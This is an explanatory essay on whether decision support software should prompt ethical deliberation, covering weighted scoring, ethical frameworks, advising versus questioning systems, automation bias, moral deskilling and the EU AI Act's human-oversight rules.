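# Building ethical reasoning into decision support software: can a system prompt people to deliberate?

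## Decision support software and ethical deliberation

A decision support system is software that organises information, models or advice to help a person choose, but leaves the decision to them. Examples range from a spreadsheet with a scoring template to a hospital program that helps staff share out scarce medical resources and a military tool that helps a soldier judge whether to strike a target. Poszler and Lange (2024), in *The impact of intelligent decision-support systems on humans' ethical decision-making*, reviewed 45 publications on how such software affects moral choices. They describe a shift from older programs, which passed on an expert's knowledge as if-then rules, to systems that use AI and can help with many more kinds of decision. People mostly use this software when a problem has some structure but no settled procedure for solving it. Many such problems have a moral side,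 and a designer has to decide what, if anything, the software should do about it.

### Options, criteria and weights

Suppose a bakery owner needs a delivery van and has narrowed her options to an old diesel and a newer electric model. She scores each van out of ten on three criteria: price, reliability and load space. She then gives each criterion a weight based on how much it matters relative to the others, choosing 0.5 for price, 0.3 for reliability and 0.2 for load space. The software multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. The diesel, with scores of 9, 5 and 4, gets 4.5 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 6.8. The electric van, with 6, 8 and 6, gets 3.0 + 2.4 + 1.2 = 6.6. The software therefore ranks the diesel first.

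Analysts call this multi-criteria decision analysis. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), from the British Government Analysis Function, presents it as a way to choose rationally between options when objectives conflict. The result depends heavily on the weights, which can come from experts or from discussion with stakeholders, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's outline of the method. In the bakery, the owner sets them herself, and if she lowers the weight on price to 0.4 and raises the weight on reliability to 0.4, the electric van wins by 6.8 to 6.4. Because the weights matter this much, the procedure in *Use of MCDA in options appraisal of economic cases*, a note for British government analysts, ends with a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes the inputs to see whether the ranking holds.

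A limit is a condition that rules out an option however well it scores elsewhere, so it does not fit into a weighted sum. For example, if the owner's licence does not cover vans above a certain size, no saving on price makes a larger van acceptable.

The van will also stand outside a primary school every morning with its engine running. The owner's table has no row for this because she never thought of it. A designer could have the software add a criterion for the children's health and score both vans on it, or have it ask the owner a question and leave the rest of the reasoning to her.

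### Four ethical frameworks

An ethical framework is the theory or set of principles by which a person, or a system, judges options.

Consequentialists judge an act by its results. The best known are the utilitarians, who count everyone's well-being equally and favour whatever produces the most of it. They would want to know how much the exhaust harms the children and what good the bakery could do with the money it saves.

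Deontologists hold that people have duties and rights that a good enough result does not simply cancel. They usually refer to Immanuel Kant, who demanded that nobody treat another person merely as a means. A deontologist might object to the diesel because it exposes the children to a risk that neither they nor their parents agreed to, even if its total benefits outweighed its harms.

Virtue ethicists, following Aristotle, start from character and ask what an honest, fair or courageous person would do. They regard these traits as habits that people acquire by practice, so they have a particular reason to care about what happens to someone who hands moral decisions to a machine.

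Principlism comes from medicine. The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress built it on four principles: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), respect for autonomy (letting people decide for themselves) and justice (sharing benefits and burdens fairly). No principle automatically outranks the rest, so when two conflict, a clinician has to judge which matters more in that case.

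### Two senses of "heuristic"

Few people reason from an ethical theory when they have to decide quickly. They use heuristics, and psychologists disagree about how far to trust these heuristics.

Gerd Gigerenzer regards heuristics as useful rules of thumb. *Navigating the Maze*, an account of an ethics tool for managers, quotes the definition that he and Wolfgang Gaissmaier gave in 2011, which describes heuristics as "strategies that ignore information" in order to decide faster, with less effort or more accurately than a complex method would allow. Gigerenzer does not think people facing real decisions can find the optimum, so a simple rule may serve them better than an elaborate calculation based on poor data.

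In 2005, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein emphasized the errors that moral heuristics cause. He described them as shortcuts that work well enough in the ordinary cases where people learn them but lead them wrong in others. For example, when offered two airbags, many people reject the one with the lower overall risk of death if a small part of that risk comes from the airbag itself. They react to a death caused by a safety device as a betrayal, so they choose the more dangerous car.

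A moral heuristic, a short rule of thumb for moral choices, can help in one case and mislead in another. For example, asking "would I be content for this to be made public?" helps people recognize that a bribe is wrong. The question is much less reliable for an employer who wants to hire the best candidate but knows that the town despises the group she belongs to. He may dread the publicity and still be doing the right thing by hiring her. A designer who builds the question into software usually cannot know which kind of case the user faces.

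### Which step a prompt can change

In 1986 the psychologist James Rest divided moral action into four steps, which Poszler and Lange label moral awareness, moral reasoning, moral intent and moral behaviour. The bakery owner has to notice that the school makes this more than a question of price, weigh what she knows against her principles, resolve to put the children's health ahead of the saving, and then sign the order for the electric van. She can fail at any step. Even if she sees the problem and reasons well about it, she may still buy the diesel van because she has had a bad month.

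The four steps help clarify what it means for software to "prompt people to deliberate". A prompt is a question or message that the software shows the user. "Who will be standing near this van every day?" acts on awareness, while "What would you say to a parent who objected?" acts on reasoning. Neither question gives the owner the resolve to spend more money or makes the owner sign anything. A buyer who hears that a product makes staff more ethical should therefore find out which step the seller means, because good evidence about one step is weak evidence about the others.

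Software can perhaps influence users' moral intent by other means. Poszler and Lange report a study by Ebrahimi and Hassanein (2021) of people using a data analysis tool. When the tool gave details of the people behind the data, users recognised the moral issue more readily. Details or pictures of these people also made users feel closer to them and raised users' moral motivation. But the tool gave users extra information about who stood to lose, so a question might not have had the same effect.

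Rest's model is also open to question because it treats moral choice as conscious and reasoned. Many later psychologists, whom Poszler and Lange also cite, think that intuition usually comes first and reasoning follows. If they are right, a prompt that appears after the owner has made up her mind may only help her find better justifications for the diesel. Designers would then need to consider the prompt's timing as well as its content, and a longer list of reasons would not be enough to show that the prompt had worked.

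### A definition that someone can test

Ethical deliberation means noticing that a choice raises a moral question, weighing reasons on more than one side, being open to changing one's mind, and being able to give one's reasons. Each part has signs that a tester could observe.

| Part of deliberation | Step in Rest's model | What a tester could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the moral question | Awareness | The user raises it before anyone mentions ethics |
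| Weighing reasons on more than one side | Reasoning | The user gives a serious reason for the option she rejects |
| Openness to changing one's mind | Reasoning | A good new reason shifts her judgement or her confidence, and a bad one does not |
| Giving one's reasons | Reasoning | She writes an explanation that a colleague could follow and dispute |

Ethical awareness is hard to test. If a prompt mentions the school, the owner's answer cannot show that she would have noticed it on her own. A later choice made without a prompt would be better evidence.

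The definition doesn't require the user to reach the right answer. People can deliberate carefully and choose badly, and an owner who thinks again and keeps her first choice has deliberated as much as one who switches. Taking longer isn't enough to count as deliberation, since a slow user may only be confused. Poszler and Lange use a broader notion, "deliberation enhancement", which also includes absorbing more data and seeing more than two options. Both are worth having. If the software points out that the driver could switch off the engine, it has helped a great deal, though the owner may not have weighed anything.

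### Advising and questioning

An advising system gives the user an ethical score, ranking or recommendation. A questioning system asks questions or raises objections and gives no ethical verdict. For the bakery, an advising system might score the diesel 3 out of 10 for its effect on the neighbours and rank the electric van first. A questioning system might just ask who breathes the exhaust.

Poszler and Lange make nearly the same distinction, between outcome-oriented and process-oriented navigation. They divide outcome-oriented systems by who chooses the values. In a "participatory" system, the user enters her own principles and the software finds the option that fits them best. In a "heteronomous" system, the programmers choose the principles in advance, as with a tool that tells hospital staff how to allocate treatment on the principle of "sickest first". Their example of a process-oriented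 system is SocrAI, a proposed assistant that would question its user in the manner of Socrates without recommending anything.

Some designs have features of both advising and questioning systems. A system that gives a verdict is an advising one, even if it asks questions first. The tool in *Navigating the Maze*, for example, leads managers through a long series of questions and then suggests whether to go ahead. Software that warns a user when her choice conflicts with values she entered earlier is harder to classify. Poszler and Lange count it as outcome-oriented because the stored values serve as a benchmark. But if the warning leaves her free to decide that her stored values were wrong, it works more like an objection, and the software belongs with the questioning systems.

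Systems that give advice and systems that ask questions can go wrong in different ways. Advice invites overreliance, where users accept a system's output when it is wrong or without checking it. Psychologists have long known that people tend to treat a machine's judgement as final and better than their own, a tendency called automation bias. Both designs can also steer users' moral judgements towards the framework built into the system. This steering is easier to miss in a questioning system. For example, a program that asks only about total benefit has a framework, even if it never states a result. Poszler and Lange expect the choice of design to determine how far users gain in deliberation or lose skill at it, but they based this expectation on sorting what other authors had written, so it is a hypothesis for experiments to test.

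### Early proposals

Efforts to bring ethics into decision support predate current AI. *Ethical imperatives in decision support systems design* (1996) was concerned with whether a system "gives answers which are morally sound". In *Incorporating an ethical perspective into problem formulation*, Chae, Paradice and colleagues (2005) focused on an earlier stage, when someone decides what the problem is. They worried about what management writers call a Type III error, solving the wrong problem. The bakery owner makes this error if she compares vans all afternoon when she should be asking whether deliveries have to leave just as the children arrive.

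To guard against this, Chae and colleagues combined strategies for avoiding such errors with moral intensity, which covers things like how serious and how likely a harm is, and how close the people are who would suffer it. They argued that these questions belong in the design work because designers impose order on other people's behaviour. They also surveyed managers, of whom some 40 per cent felt that their organisations followed the combined model reasonably well and 23 per cent felt that theirs did not. Managers may well judge their own firms generously, so the 40 per cent is probably an upper estimate.

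Iordanis Kavathatzopoulos, who drew on the psychology of moral development, objected to tools that list principles or produce solutions. In his view, people handle moral problems badly because they mix up their values and feelings with the method of solving the problem, and a list of principles does not improve the method. He wanted software to help users consider every relevant value and every possible action, and to set out the effect of each action on each value in a matrix. The matrix is similar to the bakery owner's table, except that the user draws the conclusion from it instead of the program.

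Mathieson (2007), in *Towards a Design Science of Ethical Decision Support*, began with a person who wants to act ethically but has never worked out what that involves, or does not know how to get from her values to a decision. Software could guide her, or a group, towards a choice that reflects those values. "Design science" is research that builds useful things and uses theory to explain why they should work. Mathieson first assembled a theory from psychology, philosophy and information systems research, then derived from it the attributes the system should have. One of his prompts, based on the publicity heuristic, was "Would you like to see your decision reported in the newspaper?"

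His related chapter, *Designing a Moral Dilemma Support System*, called for features that help people understand a dilemma, choose a response and explain their analysis afterwards. It also considered what influences a person's view of a dilemma, including emotions, information about other people, and schemas, which are mental templates for familiar situations. Helping people explain their analysis matches the last part of the definition of deliberation, and a ranking of options alone does not provide that help.

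Mathieson later built a program for business teams. Oakland University's *SBA professor makes ethics easier* (2008) describes the program, called Dioptra, as the result of five years of research. Dioptra offered a simple framework of things to think about, to keep discussions on topic. Team members could type in ideas at the same time and send anonymous messages, which was meant to stop the loudest person or the boss from deciding the outcome. Dioptra gave no verdict. Mathieson said that computers can't make ethical decisions because "they aren't smart enough."

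That reason is less convincing now that anyone can get moral advice from a chatbot, but his 2007 argument does not depend on it. If the decision is meant to reflect the user's own values, even a much cleverer computer has to learn those values from the user.

The university's article is a friendly profile and reports no test of whether Dioptra improved teams' decisions. Mathieson acknowledged that he had designed it for well-intentioned people in companies with an ethical culture, and that he expected it to achieve less in firms that cared only about quarterly results.

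## Deciding whether software should carry moral reasoning

Mathieson, Kavathatzopoulos, and Chae and colleagues all assumed that decision support software should address ethics. A designer first has to decide whether it should. Suppose a hospital wants software to help its night doctors when two patients need the last intensive care bed. It could buy a plain forecast, which shows each patient's estimated chance of survival with and without the bed. It could buy a questioning system, which also asks the doctor things like whether either patient has refused this kind of treatment. Or it could buy an advising system, which ranks the two patients and recommends one.

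Few researchers have tested which of these does the most good. Only five of the 45 publications that Poszler and Lange reviewed were empirical, all from 2020 or later. In *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023) collected the reasons scholars had given for and against, and only one of the 44 publications they reviewed drew on empirical research. Twenty of the 44 were commentaries, and most referred to one of two proposed tools, so how often an argument appears is a poor guide to its strength. For example, the review found surprisingly little about justice, perhaps because the developers of METHAD, a prototype adviser, had left justice out of it.

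Poszler and Lange suggest that companies should, where possible, avoid systems that direct users according to the programmers' own principles and build questioning systems instead. They expect questioning systems to do better on autonomy, clear responsibility, deliberation and moral skill. They see no clear advantage for either kind in making people willing to act or getting them to act well. There is little data behind the suggestion, so it depends on the strength of the arguments.

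### Values already in the software

The survival forecast reflects moral choices, even though it looks like neutral medicine. Whoever designed it chose to show each patient's chance of surviving this illness rather than the number of years they could expect to live afterwards, which helps older patients. They also left out how long each patient has waited and whether one of them is a nurse who caught the infection at work.

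Chae and colleagues wanted ethics in the design work from the start because, as organisations grow, their software affects more people who had no say in it. Poszler and Lange list several ways values can enter software without being stated. Developers may train a system on data that under-represents some groups, or add features that nudge users towards whatever earns the company money. Some of the scholars in Benzinger and colleagues' review worry that hospitals or insurers could adjust predictions to suit their budgets. If software will contain values anyway, its designers should write them down where a doctor, a family or an inspector can object to them.

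That is a good argument for disclosure but a weaker one for putting moral reasoning in the software, because a two-page note could disclose the same values without any ethical scoring. An ethics feature might even make the remaining hidden values harder to spot. A doctor who sees a score labelled "fairness" may assume that somebody has dealt with fairness, when the score covers only the part that a programmer could turn into numbers.

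Another advantage of explicit reasoning is that other people can audit it. If the software ranks patients by a written rule, an inspector can run last year's cases through the rule and see whether disabled patients kept losing out. She can't do that with doctors' unrecorded judgements. But auditing works much better for a written rule than for a system that has learned from data in ways nobody can easily interpret. It also covers only the software's part in the decision, because the record doesn't show whether a doctor thought about the ranking and agreed with it or followed it because she was exhausted.

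### What people overlook, and whom they can ask

*Rage Against the Authority Machines*, by Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, uses charitable giving to illustrate the ordinary reasons people make moral mistakes. A donor may not know how the charity uses her money. She may choose a cause at home because it moves her, although the money would do more good elsewhere. Or she may know all this and still spend the money on herself. Software can supply the missing information and perhaps point out the bias, but it is less clear how it can help someone who already knows what she should do.

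People under pressure are more likely to overlook something they would readily agree matters. According to work reviewed by Benzinger and colleagues, relatives who have to decide for an unconscious patient often find it hard to separate the patient's wishes from their own. Soldiers may also fail to think of civilians in time, and Poszler and Lange mention software that alerts them when civilians are present.

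However, the same pressure limits what the software can achieve. Poszler and Lange cite a warning from the philosopher Shannon Vallor about systems that give the user only a short time to veto a suggestion. This encourages the user to fall back on heuristics, which the software should prevent. A question at the wrong moment also takes time away from the patient.

A designer can try to improve a moral decision without putting any moral reasoning in the software, because often the people deciding are missing a fact. The proposed Patient Preference Predictor, which appears in much of the literature that Benzinger and colleagues reviewed, would use data about similar people to estimate what treatment an incapacitated patient would have wanted. Critics object that this reduces the patient to demographic traits, and that people's preferences change too much to predict well. But the program would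 only forecast a preference, and the family and doctors would still have to decide what to do.

A better argument for going further is that ethics support is scarce. Many hospitals have clinical ethics services, whose staff help doctors and families with hard cases, but availability varies between countries. A doctor in a small hospital or a general practice may have nobody to call and, without ethics software, may get no help at all. Benzinger and colleagues note that doctors and nurses who feel unable to handle moral decisions report more stress, which can lead to burnout and, in extreme cases, resignation.

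It is unclear whether the software is better than no help. Benzinger and colleagues point out that specialists still disagree about how to measure the quality of human ethics services, which makes it hard to show that a program comes close to them. A hospital could also treat a cheap program as a reason not to hire an ethicist. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, explains that hospitals have tended to leave such decisions to people because the decisions carry heavy responsibility, depend on the details of the case, and call for empathetic conversation. Hospitals that use the software would still need people to talk with families.

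### An adviser with better judgement than its user

Some philosophers have hoped that software could give moral advice as well as reminders. In 2015, Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed a "moral AI" that would advise users based on values they had chosen themselves. In 2018, Savulescu and Alberto Giubilini developed the idea into an "artificial moral advisor". They drew on Roderick Firth's 1952 ideal observer theory, which explains moral judgements in terms of how someone would react if they knew all the relevant facts, could vividly imagine them all, and had no personal stake or passions. No human comes close to this ideal, but software can take in far more information than a person and has no personal stake, such as a career, in the outcome. Because the advisor would apply the user's own standards, it would improve her judgement without imposing anyone else's standards.

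This depends on her standards being good. Poszler and Lange quote a reply by Volkman and Gabriels (2023), who say that users who enter the wrong values may simply become "more consistently wrong". Even people with decent values may describe them poorly. Someone who tells the software that family comes first may be thinking of her children, and be appalled when it later advises her to give her brother a job.

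Michał Klincewicz argued in 2016 that if people's values are part of the problem, the software needs moral principles of its own. It should give a definite yes or no when someone asks whether to report a colleague. This would correct some bad values, but only if the designer's values were better than the user's. The designer therefore has to choose between repeating the user's mistakes and imposing the designer's mistakes on the user.

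Giubilini and Savulescu also expected their advisor to be consistent. Poszler and Lange report that Krügel and colleagues tested the 2023 version of ChatGPT and found that it gave contradictory advice on the same moral issue. Models have changed a lot since then, so a buyer should repeat the test on the product she is considering. She can do this easily by giving the system the same dilemma twenty times in slightly different words and counting how often its answer changes.

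### Disagreement, and cases that no rule covers

Philosophers have argued about utilitarianism for two centuries without settling the question. Software that advises doctors by ranking patients by expected survival applies one side of that argument in every hospital that buys the software. A doctor with odd moral views affects her own patients, and her colleagues can argue with her. Widely used software could leave a whole profession with one view and few people in the habit of questioning it. Several of the scholars whom Poszler and Lange reviewed fear that this would slow moral progress, which depends on dissent. Some rules from fifty years ago look bad today, and rules that look reasonable now may look just as bad in another fifty years.

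One reply is that people who disagree about moral theories often agree about cases. Doctors who disagree about Kant can still agree that a hospital bed should not go to the highest bidder, and a designer can build that limit into the software without taking a side in the dispute over Kant. A designer can also represent several theories and show where they differ. And a hospital that leaves ethics out of its software still allocates beds on some basis.

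The objection also applies to systems that ask questions, since "Which patient would gain more years of life?" and "Has anyone already promised this bed?" come from different moral theories. Poszler and Lange cite the view that such systems have "axiological neutrality", meaning that they favour no particular values, but this seems to overstate how neutral they are. The real advantage of these systems is that a doctor can dismiss a question she thinks is irrelevant more easily than she can analyse a score.

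Other critics doubt that anyone could write moral judgement down as rules, even if everyone agreed about morality. John McDowell argued in 1979 that a kind person sees what a situation calls for rather than working from a set of rules. If someone tried to turn her outlook into rules, he thought, cases would keep coming up in which she could see that following them mechanically was wrong.

Jonathan Dancy argued that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case can count for nothing, or count against it, in another. If I have borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to give it back to you. But if I then learn that you stole it from the library, having borrowed it from you may be no reason at all to return it to you. His argument challenges a basic assumption of the scoring method in decision software, which is that each criterion can be given a weight that holds in every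 case.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have replied that a principle can include its own exceptions, such as "return what you borrow, unless the lender stole it." McDowell would expect the list of exceptions never to end. That may not be a problem for software that handles one kind of decision on one kind of ward, because its designer needs a list that is good enough for that ward and a doctor who can overrule it.

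A designer could instead do without written rules. A system can learn from past cases or from large amounts of text, and today's language models respond to details that no programmer listed. Biller-Andorno and Biller wrote in 2019, in an article that Benzinger and colleagues cite, that algorithms still had difficulty with context, though they were describing much weaker systems. But one argument for explicit moral reasoning is that an inspector can read it, and a system without written rules loses that advantage, so it is hard to see how one system could fully satisfy both McDowell and the auditor.

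A system that asks questions avoids most of this difficulty because it only has to raise a consideration, and the user judges how much weight it deserves in the case at hand. However, a fixed list of questions can still miss the consideration that matters.

### Taking a moral answer on trust

Landes and colleagues describe two ways for Rahij to let Sonja know that it is raining. He can tell her, and she takes his word for it, or he can point at the window so that she sees for herself. They call the first deference and the second inspiration. Either is enough for deciding whether to go for a walk.

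Alison Hills argued in 2009 that morality is different. In one of her examples, Eleanor asks a reliable friend whether it is wrong to eat meat. He says it is, and she believes him without thinking further. Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why, so she can't explain it to anyone else or work out whether the same reasons apply to wearing leather. Landes and colleagues argue that a user who follows software's advice without understanding it may likewise do the right thing for years and be no better at moral decisions when the system fails.

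David Enoch defended moral deference in 2014 with an argument about risk. If you are unsure whether an act would wrong someone, and you have good grounds for thinking that another person judges such questions more reliably than you do, relying on your own judgement raises the chance that you will wrong somebody. Enoch accepts that someone who defers is missing something valuable, but he denies that having it justifies the extra risk to others.

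Enoch's argument applies only if there are good grounds for trusting the adviser, and most ethics software provides weak ones. A doctor may have twenty years' experience of a colleague's judgement, but she has no such record for a new program, and there is no agreed measure of good ethical advice to use instead. Deference is easier to justify when the software has a narrow task with answers that people can check, such as applying the hospital's published policy on who gets a bed.

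Enoch is also considering someone who decides to defer, while users of software may drift into it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight simulator study in which pilots had to deal with an engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly told them to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots did so, although their instruments showed that this was the wrong engine. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake.

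Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, where people follow the machine without looking at easily available evidence, from strong automation bias, where they follow it even after looking at contrary evidence. They regard the weak kind as something like negligence. The strong kind troubles them more because the operator has handed over her own judgement when she owes it to other people to use it. They also report that this bias tends to grow when a system recommends a specific action rather than only supporting the user's analysis, which is a reason to worry more about systems that give advice than about systems that pose questions.

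These results may not carry over to ethics. The pilots had a correct answer on the panel in front of them, and doctors facing a moral dilemma usually don't. People can also make the opposite error and ignore good automated advice after seeing the system make a mistake. A doctor with firm moral convictions may well trust a machine's ethical advice less than the pilots trusted an engine fire warning.

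Landes and colleagues recommend a Socratic assistant like SocrAI. A question can help even when it comes from an unreliable source, because the user checks the answer herself, whereas advice from such a source is much less useful and can do harm. One of their examples illustrates how an unreliable source can help. Sonja and Rahij have a running joke in which one tells the other that the statistics in their latest paper are wrong. One day Rahij makes the joke, and Sonja thinks again about her draft and finds a real mistake that Rahij knew nothing about.

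### Losing moral skill

Like virtue ethicists, Vallor sees moral skill as a habit. Her main worry is that people who leave moral decisions to machines will lose that skill over the years, which she calls moral deskilling. Landes and colleagues compare it to the way people who always follow satellite navigation get worse at finding their own way. Few people mind losing the ability to read a map if they gain something more useful, but Landes and colleagues think no such trade is acceptable for moral skill, because it is valuable in itself and part of being human.

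Others expect a more mixed result. Nigel Biggar, whom Poszler and Lange cite, thinks that soldiers who use AI might have less occasion for physical courage but more for prudence. Vallor herself allowed that technology could improve moral skills as well as erode them, depending on how people design and use it.

Medicine offers a few measurements of ordinary deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors examine the bowel with a camera. The centres had introduced an AI tool to help detect adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

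Nineteen experienced doctors carried out these 1,443 examinations. Before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards the rate was 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The drop of six percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but its size remains uncertain.

The comparison also doesn't prove that the AI caused the fall. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the tool, and the patients or the season could have differed between the two periods. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reported that the researchers were surprised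 that experienced doctors were affected, and that the fall was steeper in centres that had started with higher detection rates. The steeper fall is consistent with deskilling, but it could also have a simpler explanation, that those centres had an unusually good three months and then returned to normal. A buyer who wants to rely on the Polish figures should also read *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which reports a prospective trial with doctors of different levels of experience.

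Neither of the two reviews of ethics software offers a comparable measurement of moral skill. The material Poszler and Lange gathered on moral deskilling consists of arguments, and they call for studies that follow users over time. Their search ended in December 2023, so later studies may have begun to fill this gap.

Moral skill is harder to measure than skill at finding adenomas, because a pathologist can confirm an adenoma but no laboratory test can confirm that a bed went to the right patient. A hospital could still borrow the Polish design by having doctors discuss written cases, without any software, before their ward adopts it and again six months later. A tester would record which moral questions the doctors raise unprompted and how well they defend their choices. Ideally, doctors on a ward without the software would do the same, so that the tester could rule out a general change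 among doctors.

Such a test would be worth running on questioning systems too. Their defenders plausibly say that answering questions gives users practice in moral reasoning, but a doctor who has software to raise the moral questions for her gets less practice at noticing them. After a year of good prompts, she may reason better about the issues the software raises but be slower to notice any it misses.

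### Responsibility and the box to tick

According to an account that Poszler and Lange cite, a person is responsible for an outcome only if she has some control over it and knows what else she could have done and what would have followed. A doctor who accepts a ranking she cannot explain has less control and less of this knowledge. The software can't take the blame in her place, since punishing it would be meaningless. The programmers never met the patient, so each person involved can blame someone else.

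The hospital can answer part of this by deciding in advance who is responsible. Poszler and Lange suggest that an advising system should disclose the moral position behind its advice and tell users that they remain accountable for how they use it. But such a notice doesn't give a doctor any more control. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss reports that Israeli military analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds approving each target listed by an AI system called Lavender. If the analysts had no time to check, Jovchevski and colleagues would call this wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias. That would put much of the blame on whoever arranged the work that way.

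A more everyday objection is that people will treat an ethics screen as a box to tick, as they do a website's terms and conditions. A doctor might see "Have you considered the patient's wishes?" forty times a month, learn that "yes" dismisses the question, and stop reading it. The hospital would then be worse off than with no screen, because it would have forty records that she had considered the patient's wishes, whether or not she had. Managers who want proof of compliance may even prefer the screen to work this way.

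Designers can reply that the failure of bad questions doesn't rule out good ones. The software can ask rarely, only when something in the case makes the question relevant, and require an answer that nobody could give without thinking about this particular patient. Whether that works is an empirical question, and it probably depends at least as much on whether anyone in the organisation reads the answers as on how the questions are designed.

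Deference and blurred responsibility are the only objections of the six that tell almost entirely against advising systems.

| Objection | Advising system | Questioning system |
|---|---|---|
| No theory commands agreement | Applies to the ranking | Applies to the choice of questions |
| Rules cannot capture moral judgement | Applies to fixed weights, less to systems that learn from cases | Applies only to what a fixed list omits |
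| Trust without understanding | Applies | Applies only if the questions are leading |
| Loss of moral skill | Threatens noticing and reasoning | Threatens noticing |
| Blurred responsibility | Applies | Hardly applies, as the user makes the judgement |
| A box to tick | Applies | Applies with more force, as the system does nothing without the user's effort |

### What Article 14 requires

European law will soon require some safeguards against overreliance. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be in a position to:

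- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override what it produces;
- stop it.

The measures should be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

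Article 14 does not apply yet. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the rules were delayed partly because the standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies need.

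A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private clinic that buys an advising system in 2027 could therefore use it for years without the protection of Article 14, unless it writes the same requirements into the contract.

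The Article leaves open whether software should contain moral reasoning, and much ethics software will fall outside it. A spreadsheet like the bakery owner's isn't AI, and a program that asks managers general questions about their plans is unlikely to count as high-risk. Where the Article applies, it requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but it sets no measure of whether they catch the system's mistakes. Jovchevski and colleagues want designers to go further and add friction, for instance with "reflection machines" that make an operator stop and think before accepting an output.

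### Which design suits which decision

A designer should leave out any ethical component when the problem is a missing fact, when users have no time to think about a question, or when the organisation does not intend to act on the answers. In the last case, answering would become a formality and leave a misleading record. The designer should still publish the value judgements behind what the software shows, including the choice of what to forecast.

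A questioning system makes sense when users have some time and the authority to act on what they notice, and when reasonable people disagree about the answer or the important details vary from case to case. It also suits a new product of unproven reliability, because a poor question does less damage than poor advice. The designer should expect some users to ignore the system and occasionally check whether users still notice moral issues when it is switched off.

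The case for an advising system is strongest when the same narrow decision comes up often and an authorized body has already settled the standard in public. People can then check the advice against the standard, and the user can find out the reasons for the advice and reject it. The designer also needs evidence that people decide better with the advice than without it. If the standard is still in dispute, the system will settle it without anyone having decided that it should.

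Allocating the last intensive care bed probably calls for different software at different times. At four in the morning, the doctor needs the forecast and any record of what the patients wanted. Questions meant to prompt deliberation belong in the daytime meeting where the hospital writes its policy on beds, with patients' representatives present. Once that policy exists, a system that shows the night doctor what it implies, and lets her overrule it if she gives a reason, would be much easier to defend.

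## Turning ethical theories into criteria, limits and rules of thumb

To build an ethical theory into software, a designer has to turn it into something a program can store, such as a number, a condition or a question. The clinic case, an invented decision, shows how much depends on which form the designer chooses.

A regional health service can afford one screening programme. Plan A screens people who are in the city's hospitals for other reasons, without asking their consent. Plan B invites people in the city to be screened. Plan C sends a mobile clinic round the villages. The staff estimate each plan's total benefit in years of healthy life, and how many of those years would go to the worst-off group, the poorest people in the region.

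| Plan | Total benefit | Share going to the worst-off group | Respects consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: screen without asking | 100 | 20 | No |
| B: invite people in the city | 80 | 10 | Yes |
| C: mobile clinic in the villages | 60 | 45 | Yes |

People can accept every figure in the table and still disagree about which plan to choose. Those who want the largest total choose Plan A, those who treat consent as a limit and then look for the largest total choose Plan B, and those who put the worst off first choose Plan C.

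### Adding up benefits

Consequentialism looks like the easiest theory to program, since the software only has to add up each option's benefits and pick the largest total. It is also popular with researchers. In *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) reviewed 60 papers, mostly on ethical principles in computer science, and found far more discussion of utilitarianism than of principles such as "do no harm".

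Somebody first has to decide what counts as a benefit. Woodgate and Ajmeri list several candidates, including pleasure, satisfied preferences and income. The health service chose years of healthy life, so its total excludes the weeks of fear that a false alarm causes a healthy person.

The total also includes only the effects that somebody estimated. If people learn that the hospitals screen patients without asking, some may stay away the next time they are ill. A consequentialist would subtract that loss from Plan A's total, and if it came to more than 20 years, Plan B would have the higher total. A program that recommends Plan A from this table may therefore be applying consequentialism badly.

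A plain sum also gives each extra unit the same value as the last. The Government Analysis Function's guide avoids this by drawing a value curve for each criterion. In its example of a crisis call service, raising capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value, while raising it from 180 to 200 adds only about 10.

### Duties as limits or penalties

A designer can treat the duty to ask for consent as a limit, so that the program drops Plan A before comparing the others. Or she can subtract a penalty of, say, 30 years from any plan that breaks the duty. Plan A then scores 70 and Plan B wins with 80, just as it does under the limit. But if Plan A's benefit were 120, it would score 90 and win, because the penalty lets a gain of more than 30 years outweigh the duty.

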